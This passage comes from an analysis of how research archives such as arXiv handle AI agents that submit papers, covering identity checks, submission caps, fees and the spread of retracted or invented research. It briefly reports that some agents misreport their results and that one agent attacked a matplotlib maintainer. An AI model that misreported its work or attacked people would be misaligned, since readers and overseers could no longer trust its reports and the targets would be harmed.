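| Document check | Somebody presented an identity document that passed | Who uses the account afterwards | Rarely, if the platform compares documents |
| Proof of personhood | A distinct human enrolled | Which human, and who uses the credential now | Only with other people's credentials |
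| On-chain registry | Some key holder controls the agent's entry | Who that is, and whether the agent works | Yes, for a transaction fee |

A digital signature belongs in the first row, because it proves control of a key but not honesty or independence.

ORCID's *Terms and Conditions of Use* require users to be adults, to register only themselves and to enter accurate information, but ORCID accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of the data and no obligation to police these rules. An ORCID iD is therefore not proof of identity, though people often treat it as such. It becomes stronger evidence when someone else confirms part of the record, such as a university confirming that it employs the person. ORCID's *Registry Release Notes* cover work in 2026 on verified email domains and affiliations, so a platform could ask for an iD with a confirmed employer.

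Proof of personhood comes closest to the authority that Douceur's result requires. The best-known version, World ID, scans a person's iris to check that the person hasn't enrolled before. World suggests that websites admit agents that present a token linked to a verified human, so that one user can't flood a site with agents. It reports nearly 18 million verified people and nearly 1,000 scanning devices, according to Briefly's *World ID wants you to put a cryptographically unique human identity*. Those people make up about 0.2% of the world's population. Biometric Update notes that regulators have often objected to how the company collects iris data.

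ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for listing agents on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. Anyone can register an agent and get a permanent number linked to a file describing the agent. Clients can then score the agent from 0 to 100, and outside validators can report whether its work passes their checks.

According to the specification, Sybil attacks remain possible, and registration can't guarantee that an agent behaves as its file describes. An agent can also choose who rates it, because a client needs its signed permission before leaving a score, much as dishonest authors chose their own reviewers. The designers expect other services to work out which raters deserve trust, but those services would need to know who runs the raters, which is the problem the platform started with.

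### What archives require now

Until January 2026, a first-time author could submit to arXiv with just an email address from a recognised research institution. Since 21 January, anyone who hasn't already posted in a section has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. In Science, Jones (2026) quotes Ralph Wijers, chair of arXiv's editorial council, as saying the change was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. According to *Math Endorsement*, mathematics authors can still be endorsed automatically, but only if they have an institutional email and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted.

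An arXiv endorser should know the applicant or see the paper, and should check that the paper suits the subject area, but doesn't have to read it in detail or confirm that it is correct. An applicant needs only one endorsement, so under Douceur's analysis, a single corrupt endorser could let in any number of fake authors.

arXiv's rules make this slower and riskier than it sounds. A newcomer can't endorse others until he or she has posted a certain number of papers in the field, and only papers at least three months old count. Fake authors therefore can't start admitting more fake authors straight away. arXiv also knows who endorsed whom, so it can trace a group of bad accounts to the person who let them in and stop that person from endorsing anyone else.

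The rules require endorsers to approve only authors who are submitting their own work, not third parties or proxies. An agent that files for a laboratory closely resembles a proxy. The natural solution is for a member of the laboratory to get the endorsement and take responsibility for what the agent submits.

SocArXiv requires only that the submitting author have a public ORCID iD with the same name as the paper and the account. It doesn't yet require anyone to have confirmed the ORCID record. Its moderators accept that the check isn't foolproof but hope it will add a step for scammers and expose pseudonyms, which they don't allow. An agent could fill in the ORCID form in about a minute, so the rule probably works best against people who make little effort to evade it.

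Some work on researcher identity addresses honest confusion over names rather than fraud. The ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, has to match papers to authors when several people share a name or one person publishes under several. In February 2026, *New ORCID iD based author representation* (Post, 2026) asked authors to create an ORCID iD and link it to their profile on OpenReview, which many conferences use for peer review. This helps distinguish two people called Wei Wang, but it wouldn't stop someone from inventing an author.

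None of the main identifier systems has an obvious place for agents. Crossref and DataCite issue DOIs for research outputs, while ORCID issues iDs for people (ORCID, 2022). ORCID's terms rule out an iD for Petrel because only adults can register, and only for themselves. The laboratory could get a DOI for Petrel's code, but that would identify the software, not the copy that filed a particular report. Crossref's new metadata format can record more of the ways people contribute to a paper, but it still describes contributors as people.

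A new type of identifier would be easy to create but, like a DOI, it would be only as useful as the information and upkeep behind it. Hargitt and Smith (2026), who advise publishers on AI, make this point about identifiers in general. A number for Petrel would help readers only if it led to an entry listing Petrel's operator, underlying model and past filings, and if somebody kept that entry up to date.

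### Can an agent be an author?

Knowing who runs an agent doesn't settle whether the agent should get credit as an author.

Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that an agent shouldn't be an author, because nobody can hold it morally responsible for its work. He also objects to calling agents scientists. He says the people who use agents have to supervise them, disclose what they did and answer questions about the results.

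The best reason for this view is that authorship is partly a promise to face the consequences. Petrel can explain its analysis and file a correction, but penalties don't work on it. Under arXiv's policy since May 2026, authors are responsible for whatever their AI tools produce, and obvious AI slop can get them banned for a year, as 404 Media reported. A researcher has good reason to fear such a ban, but if arXiv banned Petrel, the laboratory could register the same software under another name that afternoon. And if Petrel were the only author, the laboratory could blame it for everything.

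Dogah argues that agents should be named because this makes their work visible. Traxia would give each agent a signed identity, a contribution log that nobody can alter and its own version of the h-index. Zhang and colleagues found that some agents misreport their results far more often than others, so knowing which agent wrote a paper could help readers decide how carefully to check it. An author list that names only people leaves out this information.

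Listing only people as authors can also mislead readers. A researcher whose agent writes 50 papers over a weekend can sign all of them but can't have followed the work in any detail. It seems better to show this in the record than to pretend that the researcher wrote them.

However, a track record is harder to build for an agent than for a person. If other laboratories confirm 190 of Petrel's 200 replication reports, its success rate is 95%. That rate is a poor guide to report 201 if the laboratory switched Petrel to a new model the night before. The laboratory could also abandon a bad record by giving Petrel a new name. On a platform that gives newcomers a neutral score of 0.5, any agent with a score below 0.5 would benefit from this.

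### A named agent with an accountable operator

Pennock wants users to disclose what their agents contributed, and Dogah links every agent to a human researcher. A platform can largely satisfy both by recording who contributed to a paper separately from who is responsible for it. Petrel's sensor paper would list the agent as a contributor, with its model and version; the laboratory as its operator; and the person who approved that version of the paper. Readers could look up Petrel's history, and anyone with a complaint would know whom to contact.

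An operator's history should carry over from one agent to the next. The laboratory then gains nothing by abandoning Petrel, because its next agent starts with the same operator's record. The platform can also count the 31 agents in the voting example as one voice. It still has to prevent one person from posing as several operators, but that is easier because it can check each operator carefully, which it couldn't do for every agent.

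Operators can't reasonably be blamed for everything their agents do. The operator of the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer says they never told it to. It would be fairer to require operators to answer complaints, correct mistakes and shut down a misbehaving agent. Wikipedia already expects something similar of people who run bots. An operator who knew about a problem and ignored it would deserve a heavier penalty than one who had just found out.

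Operators may also become unreachable. If a doctoral student registers an agent and then leaves the university, a complaint sent two years later may go to an email address that nobody checks. The platform should therefore record an organisation as well as a person. More than 105,000 research organisations already had a public identifier by 2024. Independent researchers have no organisation, so the platform would need another way to stay in touch with them, such as asking them to confirm their contact details every year.

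None of this shows that two operators are independent. Two professors with verified passports can still run a small review mill through their agents, but an identity check makes the mill easier to investigate because the same two names repeatedly appear together.

### What identity checks cost honest people

Identity checks tend to be hardest on people outside universities. engrXiv (2025), a preprint server for engineering, reports that AI slop often comes from "independent researchers" who may not be real. SocArXiv's moderators also get a disproportionate share of their junk from independent scholars. But most independent scholars could still be honest. If they sent an archive 150 of its 1,000 submissions, including 40 of its 100 junk papers, their junk rate would be nearly four times everyone else's. Excluding them would still reject 110 good papers to avoid 40 bad ones.

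*Open Letter* (2026) gives one such researcher's account of arXiv's endorsement rule. The researcher sent arXiv a critique with six questions about how it governs the endorsement system, disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, but finding an endorser can be hard. arXiv advises newcomers to find one they know personally and not to email large numbers of strangers. This is easy for a doctoral student with a supervisor and much harder for a retired engineer or somebody at a college where nobody has posted to arXiv before.

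Other checks have similar problems. A computing puzzle favours whoever has the most processors, and an iris scan may require a trip to another country. A platform meant to help poorer laboratories take part, such as Traxia, should be especially careful with such checks.

Real names can also deter small laboratories from criticising powerful ones. To avoid this, the platform could verify the operator privately and publish a pseudonym that stays the same from one report to the next. It could still count all the operator's agents as one source and pass on complaints. But the critic has to trust the platform to keep their identity secret, and a leak like Moltbook's would expose every critic. A proof-of-personhood credential could reduce that risk by showing that the critic is a distinct human without giving the platform a name, but then nobody could find the critic if the report turned out to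 be fabricated.

Strict checks also make verified accounts worth buying. ERC-8004 lets an agent's owner transfer the agent and its history to somebody else. A laboratory could build up an agent's good record for a year and then sell the agent to a paper mill. The blockchain records the transfer, so a platform could discount the agent's record from before the sale. But if the seller handed over the private key instead, the blockchain would show no transfer.

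How well a check resists this trade depends on what the seller could lose. Someone who never plans to publish research could rent out a World ID for a few dollars and lose little if every preprint server banned it. An established physicist who sells arXiv endorsements risks losing the right to endorse and their reputation. Endorsement is therefore probably harder to buy than proof of personhood, but also much harder for an honest outsider to get.

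A platform can ease this conflict by requiring less proof when less is at stake. ERC-8004's designers apply the same principle to agents, with lighter checks for ordering a pizza than for a medical diagnosis. On a research platform, anyone with a working contact address could post a paper, but its citations and reviews wouldn't count towards anybody's total until the platform had verified the operator. The provisional route proposed in the open letter is similar, and would let arXiv staff review a newcomer's paper themselves. The retired engineer could then publish without knowing a professor, and twenty unverified agents couldn't raise their citation totals by citing one another.

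## What rate limits are needed, and what do they cost?

Even if a platform refuses to count unverified agents' citations, somebody still has to look at what those agents submit. Rate limits protect that person's time. The best evidence on how well rate limits work comes from arXiv, which restricted two kinds of paper in October 2025 and capped submissions from every submitter a year later.

### From a content rule to a cap

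The 2025 rule covers review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion. Authors in computer science must now prove that a journal or conference has accepted such a paper before arXiv will post it. 404 Media quotes arXiv as saying that language models have made papers "fast and easy to write", especially papers with no new results. The Decoder points out that arXiv had never officially accepted either type, but moderators used to allow them at their discretion.

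The rule saves moderators time by relying on outside reviewers. It also delays useful surveys by months and shuts out any that no journal accepts. SocArXiv went further in November 2025 and turned away most papers about AI for about three months. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause reduced the pressure on moderators and gave SocArXiv time to write a policy.

arXiv's rule didn't cover ordinary research papers, and those kept coming. The server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris. The last of these months also brought almost 9,000 support tickets. In 2023, arXiv had about one ticket for every seven submissions, and by September 2026 it had one for every four or five. If arXiv counted tickets the same way in both years, the average submission now causes more work than it used to. Steinn Sigurðsson of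 arXiv told CERN Courier that rejections had climbed and that the number of papers held back for a closer look had climbed faster still.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new submissions per calendar month. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, the limit covers all subject categories together and counts rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits. An author who withdraws a paper before arXiv announces it gets the slot back. A separate limit of one revision a week applies only after the fifth version. Since 2024, arXiv has also allowed each person no more than three active submissions at once, much like curl's cap on open pull requests.

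arXiv calls the monthly cap a stopgap. Moderators used to slow down the occasional person who submitted far more papers than anyone could plausibly write, but AI tools have made it unclear how many that is. Boboris explains that the cap gives arXiv time to work out what to expect of authors who use these tools, and to improve its own moderation software.

### Why submissions kept rising

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026, the first month under the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 52% more than in October 2025 and 4% more than in September 2026, which also had 22 weekdays. September's total was about 55% above the year before, if the research institute Data & Society's figure of 26,000 for September 2025 is right. Growth hardly slowed, but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived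 without the cap.

Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, offers the best explanation so far in a 2026 study of arXiv's monthly totals. Contaldi first looked for months in which the growth rate changed, without using AI detectors, and only then compared them with the release dates of AI models.

Contaldi's model treats the logarithm of each month's total as a straight line plus adjustments for the season and the number of weekdays. On a logarithmic scale, steady percentage growth is a straight line, so a change in the growth rate appears as a bend. Adding bends always improves the fit, so Contaldi compared versions of the model with the Bayesian information criterion,

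BIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + *p* ln *n*,

where *n* is the number of months, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and *p* is the number of parameters. Lower is better, and the last term penalises each extra bend.

Apart from the pandemic, the best version had two bends. The first was in mid-2022, before ChatGPT. It came from the growth of AI research and may partly reflect the recovery from the pandemic. The second came between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released models that could work for long periods without supervision. Adding the second bend lowered the BIC by 41, or by 25 after correcting for correlated errors in neighbouring months. Statisticians usually regard a difference of 10 as very strong evidence.

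The recent surge was mostly outside AI research. The number of papers with no computer science listing had grown by 8.1% a year until November 2025 and was then 17% above that trend. In mathematics, monthly submissions more than doubled in a year, from 3,945 to 8,203. Growth in theoretical particle physics rose from 4.3% to 21.6%, while growth in experimental particle physics fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. Agents would cause roughly this pattern, since they can help finish proofs but can't run collider experiments.

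The study shows only that the surge followed the new models, and Contaldi acknowledges that some other change in theoretical fields could have produced the same pattern. The data also can't be used to tell which papers involved agents or whether the papers were any good. The blogger paulgp found a much smaller change in economics, where annual growth rose from 14% in 2022–24 to 19% in 2024–26. But a two-year average would hide most of a jump that began near the end of the period. paulgp also warns that counting papers by the date of their last update exaggerates recent growth, a mistake Contaldi avoided by counting by submission date.

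To find out whether a few prolific people were responsible, Contaldi split the growth in mathematics into three parts, using the identity

papers = authors × papers per author ÷ authors per paper.

Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of authors rose by a factor of 1.64, papers per author rose by a factor of 1.14, and the average team shrank from 2.33 people to 2.09. On a logarithmic scale, the extra authors account for 67% of the growth in papers. Most of these extra authors posted only one or two papers, so the cap doesn't affect them.

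The cap could have affected at most 23.5% of the mathematics papers posted in September 2026, because the rest had no author with three or more papers that month. Even if it had blocked that entire 23.5%, and the same share in other fields, arXiv's total would have fallen only to about 30,900, still more than the 27,692 it received in October 2025. The real effect should be much smaller, because every author can still submit two papers a month and co-authors can take turns submitting.

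arXiv's own account puts more weight on prolific authors. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time (Gault (2026) reports the full statement). Dietterich and Contaldi could both be right. Contaldi's data come from papers that arXiv posted, so somebody who submitted ten papers and had them all rejected wouldn't appear, although moderators had to deal with all ten. The cap may therefore be saving moderators time even though the monthly total keeps rising. Figures on rejected and held papers since October would settle this.

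### Backlogs and identities

A queue grows when filings arrive faster than people can check them:

next week's backlog = this week's backlog + arrivals − checking capacity.

If a platform can check 1,000 filings a week and receives 1,200, the backlog grows by 200 a week. After half a year, 5,200 filings are waiting, and a new one waits more than five weeks.

The effect of a cap of two filings per person a week depends on how many of the 1,200 filings each person sends. If 1,000 people send one each and 20 people send ten each, the cap removes only 160, and the remaining 1,040 are still more than the platform can check. If 400 people send one each and 40 people send twenty each, the same cap removes 720, and the platform clears its backlog in ten weeks. Mathematics on arXiv looks more like the first case.

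The platform could also increase its capacity. If better software cut the time for each check by a sixth, the same staff could handle all 1,200 filings without a cap.

All of this assumes that each person has one account. In general,

most filings a party can make = limit × identities it controls.

At two papers a month, Petrel's laboratory would need nearly 17 years to post its 400 district papers from one account. If each of its agents had its own limit, 20 agents could post them all in ten months, and 200 agents could do it in one month.

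A stricter limit doesn't solve this. If the platform allows only one paper a month, the laboratory can register another 200 agents and carry on as before, but an honest researcher with one account loses half their allowance. Strangers online can't prove they are separate people unless some authority vouches for them, so the platform needs to attach the limit to something hard to multiply.

### What should the limit count?

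arXiv counts whoever submits the paper. This is easy to administer, but a team of 30 people can submit 60 papers a month by taking turns. A retired mathematician who works alone can submit two.

Counting each paper against every author's limit closes that gap. If a team has *k* members, each with a limit of *L*, and every paper has *a* authors from the team, the team can submit at most *Lk*/*a* papers. With 30 members, a limit of two and six authors per paper, the team can submit at most ten papers instead of 60.

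In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health began accepting no more than six grant applications a year from each lead investigator. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The computer vision conference CVPR limited each author to 25 papers the same year, and ICLR has announced author limits for 2027, according to *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026).

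These limits suit grants and conferences better than an archive. A researcher whose seventh application has to wait until January can still publish, but a researcher who can't post a result may lose credit for finding it first. An author limit also gives teams a reason to leave junior members off a paper, and a student's only paper of the year may have to wait if the supervisor has used up their slots. Somebody could also use up a rival's allowance by listing them as a co-author without asking, so the platform would need every author to confirm.

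On a platform for agents, it makes more sense to set limits per operator rather than per agent, so that a laboratory gets the same allowance whether it runs one agent or 200. But a university with 2,000 researchers shouldn't get the same allowance as a laboratory with two, so the limit should grow with the number of verified people at each operator. Those people could still lend their names to someone else, but they would risk their own records.

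| What the limit counts | How to get around it | Which honest users lose most |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Open more accounts, or have co-authors take turns | People who work alone |
| Authors | Leave real authors off, or list invented ones | Students with busy supervisors |
| Operators | Borrow other people's names | Large laboratories, unless the limit grows with staff |
| Type of filing | Label one type as another | Fields that depend on the restricted type |

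A platform can combine a limit on each operator with different allowances for different types of filing. arXiv bans surveys until someone else has approved them, but a platform could instead count each filing against the limit by the time it takes to check. If a paper takes an hour and a replication report with a complete log takes five minutes, an allowance of two hours per person per month would cover two papers or 24 replication reports. This would favour the filings that agents do best and that people can check most easily. The platform would have to measure the checking times and update them, and it would still need to catch papers labelled as replication reports.

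A limit can also lead people to submit better papers. *Submission quotas as self-screening* points out that authors often know which of their papers are best. If an author with six finished papers can submit only two, each weak paper they submit takes a slot from a stronger one. The platform doesn't have to judge quality, detect AI or charge a fee. Boboris hopes for the same effect at arXiv.

A cap on submissions gets authors to send only their best papers if they can tell which those are and can't use somebody else's slots. A researcher who wrote six papers over two years can probably rank them, but an operator whose agent wrote 400 over a weekend may not have read them. Co-authors who take turns submitting also weaken the effect, because a team with spare slots doesn't have to choose among its papers.

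### Charging instead of capping

A fee lets people file as much as they are willing to pay for. The journal California Management Review introduced submission fees on 1 September 2026 after finding that its caps weren't enough, according to *Submission quotas as self-screening*.

Fees are a poor way to deter fraud, because a fee would have to exceed the $300 that a seller can earn from 50 citations, and few honest authors could afford that. A smaller fee can still pay for checking. If half an hour of a moderator's time costs $20, a $20 fee would fund that much checking for every submission, however many arrive. But even $20 would be a serious obstacle for researchers in poor countries, whom some of these platforms hope to help. A platform could waive the fee for them, though fraudsters would then have a reason to pose as them.

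A refundable deposit costs honest people less. The author gets the money back unless the filing turns out to contain something like an invented reference or a faked run. If the deposit is $100 and the platform wrongly keeps it 1% of the time, an honest author loses an average of $1 per filing. If the platform catches half of all cheats, a cheat loses an average of $50. That is still much less than $300. Raising the average loss above $300 would take a deposit of more than $600, which is a lot for a small laboratory to have tied up. The platform shouldn't keep forfeited deposits for itself, since it would then profit from rejecting papers, much as Hindawi profited from accepting them.

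Deposits don't help with large numbers of honestly filed papers. All 400 of Petrel's district papers are correct, so the laboratory would get its money back.

Review credits, like MoltJournal's, require work from authors rather than money. This burdens people much more than agents. A person may need a day or more to write three careful reviews, but an agent could earn the same credits for 12 cents, based on the four cents per review that one journal run by agents paid. Credits are harder to earn if an editor rejects careless reviews, but then the editor has to read them.

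Proof of work requires applicants to spend computing time, as in Douceur's puzzle. Harper's *Bulletin live* describes a message board for agents that requires each new key to solve a 20-bit puzzle before it can post. Solving it takes about a million (2²⁰) guesses on average. A laptop that makes ten million guesses a second would need about a tenth of a second.

Somebody with better equipment pays almost nothing per key. If a rented graphics card makes ten billion guesses a second and costs 50 cents an hour, one dollar buys about 69 million keys. To make a single key cost that person a dollar, the board would need a puzzle of about 46 bits, which would take the laptop nearly three months to solve. These speeds are illustrative, and puzzles that require a lot of memory would reduce the graphics card's advantage.

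Harper concedes that the puzzle won't stop an adversary with money. It also applies only to registration, so a registered agent can post a thousand times without solving it again. The board also puts every new key on probation and shows this next to each post, which is probably more useful because a reader can at least see that 50 enthusiastic replies came from 50 new accounts.

### Do caps hold science back?

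Avasthi (2026) argues that arXiv's cap ties the pace of science to the time its volunteer moderators have. Someone with good AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days, and the work is still theirs because they choose the questions and judge the answers. The cap affects these people first, but it also affects a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work, or a student who wants to post several thesis chapters.

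An AI agent retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft of Contaldi's own paper in about 3.75 hours, with some 60 interactions from Contaldi, who estimates the work would otherwise have taken at least a week. At that speed, a researcher could draft ten papers in a 37.5-hour week, but under the cap arXiv would accept only two of them that month.

Avasthi also objects that rejected papers use up a slot. A volunteer's mistake can therefore take away half of an author's monthly allowance, which discourages people from submitting unusual work. The cap's supporters can reply that a rejected paper takes at least as much of a moderator's time as an accepted one. If rejected papers didn't count, someone could keep submitting junk until something got through. A compromise would be to return the slot when an author wins an appeal.

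Hahnel is more sympathetic to arXiv but warns against treating a shortage of moderators as evidence that people are publishing too much. Hahnel argues that if someone finds a correct and useful result in an afternoon, other researchers should still examine it. Hahnel also expects AI to make checking less work, and notes that the American Economic Association has already partnered with Refine, a company that provides AI feedback on papers. Cutts (2026) takes the opposite side in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*.

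Dietterich replies that the flood was already hurting careful authors, whose papers could wait days or weeks while moderators dealt with bad ones. On this view, the queue already limited researchers, and the cap spreads the delay more fairly. That is persuasive if the cap shortens the queue, which arXiv would have to show with figures on waiting times.

The limit seems to be a small burden on people who work at the old pace. In September 2025, before the surge, only 7.8% of mathematics papers had an author with at least three papers that month, and many of those authors could have asked a co-author to submit. A laboratory with three finished papers has to hold one back for a month at most. That delay can still matter in mathematics, where researchers use arXiv's timestamps to establish who proved something first.

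If a few authors cause most of the trouble, Avasthi says, arXiv should act against them rather than everyone. arXiv already tries to do this with one-year bans for AI slop, after which some authors have to publish in a reputable journal or conference before they can post freely again. But a moderator has to find evidence in each case, and research integrity experts doubt that arXiv can do this for so many papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). A cap takes little work to enforce because it needs no evidence of wrongdoing, but it also affects authors who have done nothing wrong.

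Capping only arXiv's AI category would have missed the surge in mathematics. Avasthi adds that the AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while arXiv's total only doubled, which might be a reason to cap it, but Contaldi found no jump there after November 2025.

Avasthi's main alternative is a fast lane for papers that link their claims to data, code and a history of the work. Honest researchers produce these records anyway, but a paper mill would have to invent them. This would work well for computational research, where software could do much of the checking. It would help less in mathematics, where the surge is largest, because a proof produces no instrument readings. A computer-checked proof could serve the same purpose when the author has one. Field scientists would also need a route that doesn't penalise them for work nobody can rerun.

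A fast lane would still need a limit, since Petrel's 400 papers would come with perfect records. That limit could be much higher than two and rise as the platform's capacity grows. arXiv has promised to monitor and adjust its cap, but Avasthi complains that it hasn't explained what would lead it to lift the cap. arXiv could publish a rule in advance, such as raising the cap by one whenever the typical paper has waited less than two days for three months in a row. Authors would then know what would raise the cap, and arXiv would have to report whether the queue was getting shorter.

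## What happens when a false entry is already in the record?

A cap on submissions does nothing about a false paper that an archive has already posted. Search engines index the paper, researchers cite it and chatbots repeat it, and the archive can't control any of this. False claims about a made-up disease have already spread in all three ways.

### An invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania and blamed it on blue light from screens. She wanted to show her students where language models get their information, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints. One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (2024), described a trial in which volunteers spent twelve hours a day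 under blue light for four weeks.

Anyone who read the preprints closely should have noticed the joke. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the funders included the Galactic Triad, and the text stated that the whole paper was made up.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Nature reported these examples, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarises its reporting. Some of the answers are less surprising because the questions named the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the alternatives.

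The trial went online on 6 May, so the April answers must have drawn on the blog posts or the earlier preprint. Training a model usually takes months, so the chatbots probably found this material through live web searches. A platform may therefore have only a few weeks to catch a false paper before AI systems start repeating it.

In November 2024 the journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of dark circles around the eyes. The study cited the fake research and presented bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes the paper made the chatbots treat the disease as better established. That is plausible, but she had no comparison without the paper, so nobody knows how much difference it made.

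Cureus retracted the study in March 2026, 16 months after publishing it, while Nature was looking into the case. The preprint server withdrew the trial on 10 April 2026, three days after Nature's article appeared and 23 months after posting it. Several chatbots then began to give correct answers. These corrections seem to have depended on a journalist's attention, which few false papers get.

### Search results and literature reviews

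For *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024) searched Google Scholar for two phrases that ChatGPT often produced at the time, including "as of my last knowledge update". They found 227 papers, 139 of which appeared to have been written with undisclosed use of ChatGPT. Only 19 of the 139 were in journals that the main indexes cover, but Google Scholar listed them all alongside ordinary research. Copies had also spread, with the 20 papers on health appearing at 46 web addresses and the 27 on the environment at 56.

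The search could only find papers whose authors carelessly left the phrase in, so it gives little idea of the total. A stray phrase also doesn't prove that a paper's results are false.

Google Scholar also lists some works that exist only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues later found a steep rise in such works from 2024. An author who looks one up will find the entry and may reasonably conclude that the work exists. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, warn that honest authors can cite fabricated works this way. Ordinary mistakes spread too. Xu and colleagues traced one wrong reference from a leading conference paper to later papers that had copied it.

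Journals may also retract AI-assisted papers more often, though the evidence is weak. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found words that chatbots favour in 15.8% of retracted papers from 2024, compared with 8.1% of published ones. These figures would also include papers whose authors used AI only for translation, and the researchers treat the difference as a hypothesis to test.

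False results can reach many more readers through a literature review. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, examined 10.5 million biomedical papers from 2015 to 2023. About 2.1% cited a work that a journal had retracted by January 2024. Of the 1,451 papers that cited five or more such works, 70% were reviews, compared with 12% of the papers that cited none. Reviews have long reference lists, and some may have cited the works before the retraction or only to reject them. These figures don't measure how often retracted works change a review's conclusions.

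One false paper can change a review's result a lot. Suppose a review averages five equally large studies of a fertiliser. Four find no effect on crop yields, and the fifth, which is fabricated, reports a 20% increase. The review will report an average increase of 4%, and a reader who sees only the average can't tell that all of it comes from one paper.

### Why retractions don't reach everyone

Journals often take years to retract a paper. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analysed 46,087 retractions. The median time from publication to retraction was 558 days at Elsevier, 643 at Springer Nature and 1,568, or 4.3 years, at PLoS. IEEE, an engineering society, had a median of 41 days, but nearly all of its retractions were of conference papers, and 9,526 of its 10,094 notices gave little or no explanation. These figures exclude false papers that nobody has caught.

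Papers collect citations before they are retracted. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* found that, as one would expect, retracted papers about AI had more citations the longer the journal had taken to retract them (a correlation of 0.4).

Citations fall after a retraction but don't stop. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers. Two years after retraction, they received 0.47 times as many, about two citations each that year. An earlier biomedical study that Mohasel Arjomandi cites found that only 5.4% of the passages citing a paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction.

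*Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* reports that 47.2% of citations to retracted papers came at least a year after the retraction. The study has no comparison group, and the percentage will tend to rise as time passes, so the figure doesn't show that the problem is worse in nursing.

Publishers put retraction notices on their own copies of papers, but copies on ResearchGate or a reader's laptop may never get one. In radiation oncology, 93.5% of retracted articles had a watermark, according to *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research*. PubMed has no retraction flag for about one in nine of the retracted papers it lists. The computing society ACM sometimes removes a work from public view and keeps it in a private archive. That stops new readers from relying on the work, but people who follow an old citation can't find out what it said.

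AI systems can miss even a famous retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classified the article as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. A model with web access could do better if it checks for a retraction.

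The test also happened to include three articles with "RETRACTED:" in the title. When the models received the full text of these articles, they answered correctly eight times out of nine. Three articles is a tiny sample, but a label in the text seems to work much better than a notice somewhere else.

### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv's one-year ban for AI slop requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check what a language model wrote for them. Thomas Dietterich's examples include invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an instruction to fill in a table with the real numbers. He reasons that if the authors didn't check this, nobody can trust the rest of the paper, Times Higher Education reports.

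arXiv finds suspect papers with software and through readers' complaints, its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026). A banned author can ask for reinstatement after the year. Authors who must then publish elsewhere first can typically post freely again after three peer-reviewed papers. Co-authors share the responsibility if they agreed to be listed. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper without permission, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration.

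This standard protects honest authors much better than an AI detector's score would, because a leftover chatbot remark has hardly any innocent explanation. An untraceable reference sometimes has one, since the author may have copied it from Google Scholar or may be citing an internal report. Copying a reference without reading the work is careless, but it doesn't prove that a language model wrote anything. The standard misses careful cheats, since someone who fabricates a dataset and then checks the reference list leaves no incontrovertible sign.

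Reese Richardson, who studied the sale of citations, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban at scale. Its staff would have to judge thousands of papers a year and handle appeals. If they pursue only a few, other authors have little to fear. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers posted to arXiv in August 2025 contained 3,353 invented references. If each affected paper contained two and each case took an hour, arXiv would need about ten full-time staff to handle them.

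A rarely enforced ban can still deter people who depend on arXiv, but not a paper mill that invents its authors. Zhao and colleagues also found that when an arXiv paper had invented references, its last author had 62% fewer earlier publications than comparable authors. The ban will therefore fall heavily on newcomers, including people invented by paper mills and students who made a bad mistake.

### Correcting what agents have filed

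Banning Petrel's laboratory would leave the papers it had already filed unchanged. The platform could correct, label, hold or withdraw them, but each remedy depends on information the platform has to collect when it receives a paper.

| Remedy | What the platform must record at filing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned correction | An identifier for each version, and which version each citation refers to | The old version stays readable |
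| Status label | References as identifiers, and a list of services that receive copies | Private copies stay unlabelled |
| Holding entries out of counts | Which checks the filing has passed, and who operates the agent | People and AI systems can still read the text |
| Bulk withdrawal | The verified operator, and the model, data and code behind each filing | Sound work may go too |

Versioned corrections suit honest mistakes, and the platform can notify everyone who cited the earlier version.

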